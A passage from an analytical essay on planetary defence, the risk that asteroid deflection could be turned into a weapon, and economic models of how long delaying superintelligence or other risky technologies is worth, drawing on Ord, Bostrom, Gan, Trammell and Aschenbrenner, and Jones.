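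### What could be deflected today

Warning time matters more than anything else. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by only 2.6 millimetres per second, which would move an asteroid about 80 kilometres off its old course in a year. In practice the displacement grows about three times as fast, or about 250 kilometres a year, because the change in speed also slightly changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so a push like DART's would need roughly 25 years to turn a direct hit into a near miss.

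A heavier spacecraft, or several of them, could deflect an asteroid sooner. Nugent and colleagues think a mission similar to DART could plausibly deflect an asteroid about as large as Dimorphos with years to decades of notice. No one could deflect an asteroid discovered a month before impact, but if it was small, governments could at least evacuate the area it would hit.

An asteroid's size is the other limit. An asteroid 1 kilometre across has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same spacecraft would change its speed by about 1/300 as much. One 10 kilometres across has about 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, and no fleet of half-tonne spacecraft would change its speed much. The usual proposal for large objects is a nuclear explosion.

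Nobody has tested deflecting an asteroid with a nuclear explosion, partly because the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its members to set off nuclear explosions in outer space. Governments adopted the treaty because of fallout and the arms race, but it also prevents tests of the only method we have for deflecting the most dangerous asteroids. This restraint weakens our defence against asteroids, but only mildly, because countries could presumably agree to set the treaty aside if a large asteroid was on its way, and astronomers have already found nearly all the large ones.

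### What giving up GNR would cost

DART needed none of Joy's three technologies in the forms he feared. It steered itself during its last few hours, but its guidance software was nothing like strong AI. A ban on self-replicating machines, engineered pathogens and superintelligence would not stop NASA from launching another DART.

Asteroid defence is limited mostly by shortages of money and staff. In 2005, the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects over 140 metres by 2020, but NASA missed the deadline. Its best hope of reaching the target is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat. NASA's Office of Inspector General reports that funding constraints raised the telescope's estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028. The survey will then take ten to twelve years, so NASA will probably reach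 the 90 per cent goal about twenty years late.

In May 2025, one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor, oversaw the office that coordinates NASA's planetary defence work. The DART mission cost $324.5 million, or about a dollar for each American. If we are neglecting asteroids, a larger NASA budget would help far more than progress in nanotechnology.

Advanced technology could still help in the hardest cases. If astronomers found a comet 10 kilometres across that would hit us in eighteen months, present methods would almost certainly fail, but a superintelligent AI might devise a better defence or build one faster. Such comets are extremely rare, however, and people would have to develop the AI without its causing a disaster of its own. Ord's estimates suggest that developing AI for this purpose would add more risk than it removed. He puts the existential risk from AI over the next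 hundred years at about 1 in 10, which is 100,000 times his figure for asteroids and comets. Even if his estimate for AI is a thousand times too high, AI would still be the greater danger.

### Natural dangers we can't yet stop

There is no equivalent of DART for a supervolcano. Geologists can monitor the ground for signs of an eruption, but nobody knows how to prevent one. Sulphur and ash from an eruption could dim the Sun and ruin harvests around the world for several years. Humans survived the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, but the population then was much smaller and needed far less food.

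The practical defence is to make sure that people can eat while the Sun is dim. Stored grain would help for a while. Crops that tolerate cold and food that needs little or no sunlight, such as protein from microbes, would also help. The same preparations would protect people after a large asteroid impact, which would also do much of its harm by blocking sunlight. Genetic engineering could plausibly improve both the microbes and the crops, so a broad ban on genetics might weaken our defence against the largest natural risk on Ord's list. A ban limited to engineering dangerous pathogens would still allow that work.

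Natural disease is an even stronger reason not to give up genetics. Researchers relied on genetics in responding to SARS and now use it to design vaccines. Ord puts the existential risk from naturally arising pandemics at about 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years, a hundred times his figure for asteroids. He leaves it out of his total for natural causes because farming and travel have changed how diseases spread. A pandemic would have been a better example for Kurzweil than an asteroid, because it is more likely and one of the disputed technologies helps to prevent it.

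In genetics, though, the knowledge behind a defence can also help an attacker. Asteroid defence seems to avoid this problem because the threat comes from nature and the defence looks harmless, although some astronomers have doubted that it is.

### The deflection dilemma

Deflecting an asteroid means changing its orbit, so a country that could turn a dangerous asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to turn a harmless one toward it. The aerospace engineer Dandridge Cole raised this possibility in the early 1960s, and during the Cold War people sometimes called it "Ivan's Hammer". The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro made the idea famous in 1994, when they argued that the means of deflecting asteroids could be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves.

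Sagan and Ostro argued that large impacts are rare, but that for every asteroid that hits the Earth, a great many pass fairly close and miss. A malicious government able to move asteroids could push one of these into the Earth. Sagan and Ostro did not trust every future government to refrain, given the leaders the twentieth century had produced. They wanted astronomers to keep searching for asteroids, but thought it premature to build the machinery for moving them.

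The natural chance of an asteroid over 1 kilometre wide hitting Earth is about 1 in 6,000 in an average century. Even a perfect deflection system could remove no more risk than that, so it would do more harm than good if the chance of somebody using it to cause such an impact were higher. Now that astronomers have found 95 per cent of these objects, the break-even point has dropped to about 1 in 115,000 a century. It is hard to be that confident about anything governments will do over a hundred years. A successful search therefore strengthens the argument against building a deflection system, unless it finds an asteroid that is going to hit us.

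Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the charity Founders Pledge, thinks Sagan exaggerated the danger. In *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, he argues that hardly anyone would want such a weapon, because a large asteroid would devastate the attacker's friends along with the enemy and destroy any territory the attacker hoped to capture. The attacker would also have to wait for a suitable asteroid and could use it only once, and anyone with a good telescope could see it coming.

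Attacking with an asteroid would also be much slower than using nuclear missiles, which can do the same damage in half an hour. Even at 240,000 miles an hour, which is very fast for an asteroid, it would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth, and a real attack would probably start from farther away. Ruhl points out that the conflict might be over by the time the asteroid arrived. A RAND Corporation study he cites found that an attacker could routinely find suitable asteroids with the force of nuclear weapons within a month or two, but that reaching the target would take further months at best.

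His best argument is that an attacker needs much better aim than a defender. A defender can push the asteroid in nearly any direction to make it miss, while an attacker has to hit the Earth, which is a tiny target at that distance, and usually one particular country on it. DART, for example, changed the orbit of its target, Dimorphos, by far more than simulations had predicted. That would have been welcome if Dimorphos had been heading for Earth, but the same error in an attack would probably have made the asteroid miss.

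Even if the attacker aimed well, others could push the asteroid off course again, provided they had their own deflection system ready. Ruhl's reply therefore works better if several countries have the technology than if only one does. The dilemma then gives other countries a reason to build it too, which is the opposite of what Sagan and Ostro wanted.

Ruhl thinks his weakest claim is that armies don't want indiscriminate weapons. The Soviet Union spent years developing biological weapons of doubtful military use, and a few terrorist groups seem to have wanted to kill nearly everyone. He answers that such groups would find a contagious disease much cheaper and simpler than an asteroid. In an appendix to *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, he also considers whether someone might take over a deflection mission by hacking it. The hacker would still have to aim the asteroid with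 a system built only to make it miss.

Ruhl concedes that the danger from asteroid weapons could grow if people settle other planets. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has argued that such weapons would then be more plausible, since a colony on Mars would be nearer to the main asteroid belt and could bombard the Earth without ruining its own climate. Ruhl replies that a society able to redirect asteroids would have better weapons, but he doesn't dismiss the worry. Settling space so that no single asteroid can kill everybody might therefore create the first people with a good reason to aim one at the Earth.

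Ruhl argues convincingly that asteroid weapons are unattractive this century, but neither he nor anyone else can show that the chance of someone using one is below 1 in 115,000. That figure covers only the misuse that a deflection system would add. A government determined to kill millions of people could already do so with the weapons it has.

Both sides' arguments depend heavily on timing. In *Pale Blue Dot*, published the same year, Sagan accepted that our descendants would eventually have to learn to move asteroids, since a large one is certain to come in time. He thought we could safely wait for decades, and probably centuries, while we built institutions that we could trust with the power. He was therefore proposing a pause on asteroid defence itself. NASA has since taken a step in the direction he feared by testing deflection in 2022, though on an asteroid that posed no threat.

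Asteroid defence has a dangerous use, which makes it an imperfect model of a purely protective technology. We can accept that risk mainly because asteroids are slow, visible and hard to aim. Engineered viruses give defenders none of these advantages. An attacker can make one in secret, it may spread before anyone notices, and it doesn't need to be aimed if the purpose is to kill as many people as possible. A supporter of restraint can therefore agree that NASA should build a better version of DART and still refuse to treat research on dangerous viruses in the same way.

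## How long a delay is worth

When Sagan proposed putting off asteroid deflection for decades, and perhaps centuries, he was betting that nothing large would hit the Earth in the meantime. Anyone who wants to delay a dangerous technology makes a similar bet, giving up any protection it might have provided in the hope that it will become safer. We can estimate roughly how long a delay is worth from a few numbers. The answer depends much more on engineered diseases, and on whose lives we count, than on asteroids.

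### Background risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separates "state" risks from "step" risks. A state risk comes from staying in some condition, so it grows with time, as the chance of a large asteroid impact does the longer humanity goes without a defence. A step risk comes from making a change and ends when the change is complete. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Ord calls step risk "transition risk". The state risk that humanity runs each year can be called background risk.

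Superintelligence is the usual example of a dangerous transition. Its arrival might kill everyone, but if it went well, it might protect people from war, disease and asteroids. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) points out that other technologies pose the same trade-off. A new biological capability might make disease more dangerous for a few years and much less dangerous afterwards. A project to cool the climate might end the danger from global warming or cause a catastrophe of its own. In each case, a delay gives people time to find mistakes, but the background risk continues until they act.

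### A formula for waiting

Let *λ* be the background risk per year and *p*(*T*) the transition risk after a delay of *T* years. Humanity has to survive the delay and then the transition, so its chance of surviving both is

*e*<sup>−*λT*</sup> × (1 − *p*(*T*))

An extra year of waiting lowers the first factor by a fraction *λ*. It raises the second by a fraction −*p*′(*T*)/(1 − *p*(*T*)), where −*p*′(*T*) is the speed at which the transition risk is falling. Waiting therefore helps for as long as

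−*p*′(*T*)/(1 − *p*(*T*)) > *λ*

Suppose the transition risk is 10 per cent and research lowers it by one percentage point a year. Waiting a year then raises the chance of surviving the transition from 90 to 91 per cent, a relative gain of 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1 per cent. People should therefore wait another year unless the background risk is higher than about 1.1 per cent a year.

The formula makes the strong assumption that a safe transition ends the background risk. If superintelligence removed only half of that risk, the other half would remain whether or not people waited. Each year of delay would then add only half as much risk, so people could wait twice as long for the same gain in safety.

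### From 10 per cent to 9 per cent

Suppose a delay of length *T* would cut the transition risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. Going ahead at once gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of survival, and waiting gives it *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup> × 91 per cent. The two are equal when *T* is ln(0.91/0.90)/*λ*, or about 0.011/*λ*. A longer delay would give humanity a lower chance of survival than going ahead at once.

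| Background danger | Risk per century | Longest delay worth a cut from 10% to 9% | Best delay if the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 million years | 132 years |
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | 11,000 years | 88 years |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 33 years | 33 years |
| All man-made causes except AI | About 1 in 13 | 14 years | 25 years |

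The first three risks are Ord's estimates. The fourth is his total for man-made risk minus the risk from AI, which the transition risk already includes.

The million years in the first row is a limit and not a sensible length for a pause. The last column gives the best length on the assumption, which Binder also makes, that the transition risk falls by a constant fraction each year. People should then stop waiting when it has fallen to *λ*/(*λ* + *r*), where *r* is the rate at which it falls. With only asteroids to worry about, they would wait 132 years, and the transition risk would by then be about one in ten million. (It is a coincidence that both figures for pandemics are 33.)

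Asteroid risk therefore barely matters to a temporary delay. A fifty-year pause would add a one-in-two-million chance of an asteroid catastrophe, far less than the one percentage point it would gain. But man-made dangers can outweigh that gain. On Ord's estimate, the pause would also add a 1.7 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic.

How long a delay is worth also depends on which technologies the restraint covers, because *λ* is the danger that remains during the delay. A pause on AI alone would leave people free to make dangerous viruses. Joy also wanted to limit dangerous work in genetics. If those limits succeeded, they would lower *λ* and make a longer delay worthwhile, but if they also held up vaccines, they might do the opposite.

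A frightened government would launch sooner than humanity as a whole should. In one of Binder's examples, the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year and the transition risk falls by 10 per cent a year, so humanity should wait until the transition risk is about 1 per cent. A government that saw a 1 per cent chance each year of its own destruction would launch at about 9 per cent. Binder worries that publishing a new safety technique could increase the danger by making a launch attractive to such a government while it was still too risky for everyone else. In the simplest version of the model this can't happen, because the government would have launched anyway once the risk fell to 9 per cent. It could happen if other countries would have used the extra time to persuade the government not to launch.

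### Ord's man-made estimates

The case against a long delay relies heavily on Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics. Most of the rest of his 1 in 6 for man-made risk comes from AI, at 1 in 10, and unforeseen man-made dangers, at 1 in 30. He puts nuclear war and climate change at only 1 in 1,000 each.

Ord couldn't calculate these probabilities from a record of past existential catastrophes, because there isn't one. For AI, he starts from the view of many experts that there is about an even chance that machines will outperform people at almost every task within the century. His estimate of 1 in 10 therefore implies a risk of about 1 in 5 if such machines arrive. For pandemics, he judges the risk from the history of laboratory leaks and state weapons programmes and from the spread of biotechnology. That evidence doesn't establish that the risk is 1 in 30 rather than 1 in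 300. His figures also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks, so they would be higher if he assumed that everyone carried on as now.

Estimates of the danger from AI vary enormously. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers that report medians of 5 to 10 per cent, and a forecast by the group Samotsvety Forecasting that gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. It also cites the AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, which uses 75 per cent in an example covering 18 months of very rapid progress. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

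The longest worthwhile delay is inversely proportional to the estimated risk per year. If Ord's figure for pandemics is ten times too high, the limit rises from 33 years to about 330, and a pause of a few decades would be well within it. If his total is right but all of the danger falls in the next twenty years, the limit drops to about six and a half years.

### If the delay never ends

If the background risk *λ* stays constant, the chance of surviving a delay of length *T*, *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>, approaches zero as the delay grows, however small the risk is. The average wait for a catastrophe is about a million years at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, and about 3,000 years at 1 in 30. Binder concludes that people should always launch eventually, however dangerous the technology is, because any chance of survival is better than none.

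Ord's remark that natural risks would certainly destroy a world without technological progress follows the same logic. But the formula gives no value to the time before the transition. Suppose a technology was 99 per cent likely to kill everyone and nobody could make it safer. Under the formula, launching it today is best, even if people could otherwise expect another million years, because a 1 per cent chance of survival is better than certain extinction in the end. Binder acknowledges that, in the model, success is so valuable that we can ignore whatever happens beforehand. H.F., who could be content with ten thousand years of modest civilisation, has no reason to accept that assumption.

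The conclusion also fails if people can keep lowering the background risk without going through the transition. If that risk started at 1 in 30 per century and halved every century, humanity could wait indefinitely and still have about a 93 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. A society that gave up only superintelligence might achieve this if it kept improving its telescopes, vaccines and treaties, but one that gave up all technology could not, because it would still face asteroids and volcanoes.

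### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom claims that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. That delay is about nine times the table's limit for asteroids and 300,000 times its limit for engineered pandemics.

The figures differ because they measure different losses. Bostrom asks how much of the future a delay would use up. Galaxies last for billions of years, so ten million years is less than 1 per cent of the time available, and losing it is better than a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. On Ord's estimate that we lose one part in five billion a year, the equivalent delay would be fifty million years. Bostrom doesn't subtract the danger of extinction during the delay because the reduction he describes is in the total risk, which already includes that danger.

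A real wait of ten million years would not reduce the total risk. At Ord's rate, asteroids alone would pose an almost 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in that time. Humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving all natural risks. *Astronomical Waste* therefore gives a strong reason to accept a delay that makes us safer overall, but we need something like the survival formula to tell whether a particular delay does.

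Bostrom acknowledged in the same paper that speed would matter much more to someone who cared only about people already alive.

### Counting only people now alive

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) worked out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* what follows from caring only about existing people. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore rejects the common comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette, and compares it instead to a risky heart operation on a patient who will die without it.

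Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live for about another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises their life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

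He then supposes that people can wait while safety research lowers the risk by a constant fraction each year. People with an average of 40 years left have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. This death rate plays much the same role as *λ* in the survival formula, and it is over 70 times Ord's rate for engineered pandemics. A delay that cut the launch risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent would be worth taking only if it lasted no more than about five and a half months.

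These are some of the best delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives for different starting risks:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
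| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only if the launch is very dangerous and becomes safer at a moderate pace. If it becomes safer quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly becomes safer at all, people die during the delay with little reduction in risk.

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters. He expects safety to improve fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can learn more by testing a finished system than by studying its predecessors. In one scenario, the system would normally take five years to build, and its risk would then fall at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the following year. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best plan is to build the system as soon as possible and wait 1.3 years before using it, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow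 to berth".

When he adds safety tests to the model, people launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly, instead of choosing a date in advance. This doesn't always make the launch safer. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 per cent to 16.9. This is still an improvement in the model because fewer people die during the wait.

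### How far the result can be trusted

The 97 per cent limit depends on people caring as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year. If they give each year 3 per cent less weight than the one before, the limit drops to about 44 per cent. The same discount changes Bostrom's recommendation for a launch with a 50 per cent risk and no safety progress from launching at once to never launching. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, he again recommends launching at once.

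Bostrom's death rate is also too high for short delays. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. In his model, 2.5 per cent die each year because it spreads the risk of death evenly over time, whereas most people die when they are old. With the real death rate, the longest delay worth a cut from 10 per cent to 9 per cent would be a little over a year and a half instead of five and a half months, which is still a short time.

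How long a person should want to wait also depends on their age and health. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick gain most from an early launch and that the young lose less by waiting. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an even earlier launch. He also accepts that if people expected a treatment for ageing without superintelligence, it might be best to wait as long as 50 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, although it could change his conclusion more than most of the factors he does estimate.

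In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he objects as one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom is trying to serve. Bostrom's model can also support a delay. If the risk is 80 per cent and safety research could halve it every year, the best wait under the model is 4.6 years.

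Another objection is that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only existing people. On the forum LessWrong, one reader was confused about why this view was so central. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not argue that it is the correct view or the one he would endorse all things considered. He had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left this for later. So he hasn't withdrawn the argument of *Astronomical Waste*, which implies that a launch that might well kill everyone is worth postponing for a very long time if waiting lowers the total risk even slightly.

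Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come close to the opposite conclusion. They ask what a benevolent planner would do if AI offered much faster economic growth along with some risk of extinction. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might forgo AI that could replace all human labour if nobody could eliminate the risk, because extra income benefits people less as they get richer and there is a limit to how much growth can improve their lives. Without that limit, the planner might accept the gamble. In Bostrom's analysis, people would gain centuries of extra life instead of extra income, which explains much of the difference.

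### A twelve-month pause in AI development

Gan's paper leaves out asteroids, pandemics and ordinary deaths. It considers only the danger from AI itself, and whether a pause would reduce it.

Gan imagines a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, developing stronger AI and doing safety research. Taking his main assumptions from the AI Futures Project, he assumes that at full speed it takes 18 months to get from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outdoes the top human experts at virtually all mental work. The assumed chance of people irreversibly losing control at that speed is 75 per cent. Gan also assumes that the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months.

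In Gan's model, running an AI system carries some danger each month, which he calls state hazard, and each advance to a stronger system adds further danger, which he calls step hazard. He takes these terms from Bostrom, but his state hazard comes from AI that people have already built, so it continues during a pause in development. Safety research lowers both hazards by the same proportion, and what researchers learn from one system also makes later ones safer.

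Waiting another month lowers the total danger if *mA* is greater than *w*. Here *A* is all the hazard still to come, *m* is roughly the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the hazard of running the current model for a month. At the start, *A* is 1.386, which means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe (1 − *e*<sup>−*A*</sup>), *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.00235. Waiting a month therefore removes about 50 times as much hazard as it adds. By about month 16, waiting another month adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and less of the hazard is still to come.

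Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the very start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 15 per cent, provided the laboratory used the freed computing power for safety research and developed AI at the original pace afterwards. Gan leaves out pandemic risk, but by Ord's estimate a year of it would add only about 0.03 percentage points.

The 15 per cent depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured this. He chose a value at which a year's pause, with the usual share of safety research, would cut the risk to 40 per cent, because the AI Futures Project thought strict safety rules could achieve about that. So his result estimates how well a pause would work if that group is roughly right, but it isn't independent evidence that pauses work.

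A government might also want to promise that the danger would never exceed a certain level. Gan considers a ceiling of about 5 per cent a month, along with a promise that no advance would come more than a year late, because a rival country might catch up. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would by itself be about 57 times as dangerous as this ceiling allows. The laboratory would have to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving would take 2.9 months even if the laboratory did only safety research. This would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months that the deadline allows. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no rules would let the government keep both promises.

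Gan has a plan that would fulfil both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as he assumes. The laboratory would spend a year only on safety while its computing power quadrupled, then follow its original course using a smaller share of that power. At 69 per cent productivity, the plan would leave an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, but customers would get no service for 30 months.

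### When safety research achieves little

If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would make a catastrophe more likely, because each dangerous model would stay in use for longer. In Gan's example, a rule that limited the development of stronger AI to 7.7 per cent of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use AI that was 21 months out of date to help build new models would raise it by 16.8 points.

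An early pause could still help even if nobody learned anything from it. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so the laboratory would then get through the later, more dangerous stages faster. For this reason alone, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise it.

Relying on this benefit would be unwise because Gan assumes that an advance is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. One way a pause could backfire, according to Bostrom, is that the computing power and better algorithms built up during it might cause an explosive advance when it ended. If faster advances are more dangerous, even an early pause might do harm.

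Gan's main scenario also favours pausing at the start, whereas Bostrom would hurry to finish a system and then pause. Both could be right given their own assumptions. In the variations Gan tries, a late pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and much of what researchers learned from weaker models goes out of date. If productivity triples and half of the earlier knowledge is lost, the best time for a 12-month pause is after about nine months. Pausing then leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for pausing at the start.

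Pausing too early therefore loses only three percentage points in that case, while a pause near the end of Gan's main scenario does more harm than good. This makes an early pause look like the safer mistake, unless, as Bostrom fears, people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters.

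## Whether technological progress lowers or raises total risk

How long it is worth delaying a technology depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime, and new technology keeps changing that danger. A better vaccine lowers it, and an easier way to make viruses raises it. Kurzweil's argument depends on defences keeping pace with dangers, as he thinks they did with computer viruses, while the case for relinquishment depends on them falling behind. Neither he nor Joy tried to work out the net effect on risk, but a few economists have. The strongest formal argument on Kurzweil's side is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024).

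### Less time at each dangerous stage

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin by assuming that the yearly risk of a man-made existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. For example, people may be able to engineer viruses at one stage but only learn to detect new ones quickly at a later stage. If technology keeps advancing, humanity goes through each stage once, and each stage adds danger equal to its yearly risk multiplied by the number of years spent there.

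Let *A* be the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) the yearly risk at that level, and *Ȧ* the speed at which technology is advancing when it gets there. The total risk is

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*

and the chance of surviving all of it is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>. Speed appears only in the denominator, so faster progress makes *X* smaller.

Suppose humanity has to pass through three stages of 50 years each, with yearly risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent, before it reaches complete safety. The yearly risks add up to 0.25 over the 150 years, which gives a 78 per cent chance of survival. If progress were twice as fast, each stage would last 25 years and the chance of survival would rise to 88 per cent. People living at the time might still think speeding up was a mistake, because the risk over the first 50 years would roughly double, from 5 to 10 per cent.

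If technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe will happen eventually however fast it advances, so speeding up can't make a catastrophe more likely, but it could make it happen much sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that in some versions of their model, faster growth shortens civilisation's life expectancy. That matters to anyone who values the centuries before a catastrophe as well as the chance of avoiding one.

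Permanently stopping technological progress is fatal in this model, as endless delay is under the survival formula. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of modern biotechnology again. If such setbacks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

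### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing so far shows that advanced technology will ever be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner, who decides each year how much consumption society should give up to reduce the risk. The planner might ban a dangerous production method or fund a system to detect new diseases. They assume that new technology always raises the risk if the planner does nothing, which is a large concession to their opponents.

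As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and protecting their lives matters more. A society therefore accepts dangerous technologies while it is poor, and its risk rises. As it grows rich, it gives up more and more consumption for safety, until its risk falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found one for pollution.

The risk must also fall quickly enough for the total to stay finite. This depends on *γ*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, while if it is 2, each doubling brings half the improvement of the one before. Above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, so a very rich society gains almost nothing by consuming more but would still lose everything in a catastrophe. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving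 indefinitely only if *γ* is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate.

They also assume that risk would fall if a society kept its consumption constant and spent all its new wealth on protection. If risk didn't fall even then, people would have to cut their consumption towards zero to survive, and growth would make no difference to their chances.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, which begins in 1949, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and the risk of a man-made catastrophe is now about 0.1 per cent a year. The risk rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Suddenly gaining ten years' worth of technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because it would avoid just ten years of fairly low risk. They chose some of the numbers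 to make the curve easy to see, so the example is not a forecast.

With the same numbers, catastrophe becomes certain if growth slows until technology improves by only a fixed amount each year, because risk then falls too slowly. Aschenbrenner sums up the general idea in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

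Some evidence supports the claim about wealth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that standard economic models predict people will increasingly prefer safety to growth as they get richer, and that the data seem consistent with this. But people can usually see the harm that pollution and unsafe products do and learn from it, which they can't do with an existential catastrophe.

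### When faster growth makes things worse

The argument works only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. But safety may depend partly on treaties and institutions, which improve at their own pace. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, humanity has some chance of surviving on its original path but none if technology speeds up and these safeguards don't. The example is a mathematical version of Ord's worry that humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom.

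Advancing technology may also be dangerous in itself, as when a laboratory runs an experiment that could release a virus. Suppose the risk per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power *ζ*. The time taken to reach the next level of technology is inversely proportional to speed, so the total risk of getting there is proportional to speed raised to the power *ζ* − 1. If *ζ* is 1, a thousand experiments carry the same total risk whether they take ten years or a hundred. Gan assumes that *ζ* is 1 for advances in AI. If *ζ* is 2, perhaps because people in a hurry make more mistakes, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

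A planner can change this result if one safety measure protects against many experiments. Testing sewage for new diseases costs the same no matter how many laboratories are operating, so protecting people for one busy decade may be cheaper than protecting them for five quiet ones. Protective equipment doesn't have this advantage because every laboratory needs its own.

If technological progress is the only source of danger, stopping it completely is the safest course. Slowing it down may not reduce the total risk, because people eventually run all the same experiments. This reasoning supports Joy's position more than it supports a general slowdown, since he wanted people never to take the most dangerous steps.

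Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that the planner makes the best possible decisions, given how much society cares about the future. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who think real governments fall far short of this. If a government ignored existential risk however rich it became, risk would not fall as the model predicts. The paper is also not an argument against regulation, because growth helps in the model largely by bringing strict rules sooner.

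In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Their result concerns the growth of technology as a whole, so 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, goes too far in inferring from it that pausing merely exposes us to danger for longer. A government could pause one dangerous line of research while work on vaccines, energy and everything else continued.

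### Jones on how much risk AI is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. He supposes that AI would raise economic growth from about 2 per cent a year to 10, and that each year of using it this way would carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

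Americans value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year, so a 1 per cent chance of losing it is as bad as losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption. In Jones's example, another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption, so it is worth the risk. As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, the loss would be 12 per cent, and they should never start. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration.

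How long people should use the AI depends mainly on *γ*. If *γ* is 1, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, which would make them 57 per cent richer and carry a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

In a second version of the model, all the danger comes when people first adopt AI. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting.

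| What AI brings if it goes well | *γ* just above 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
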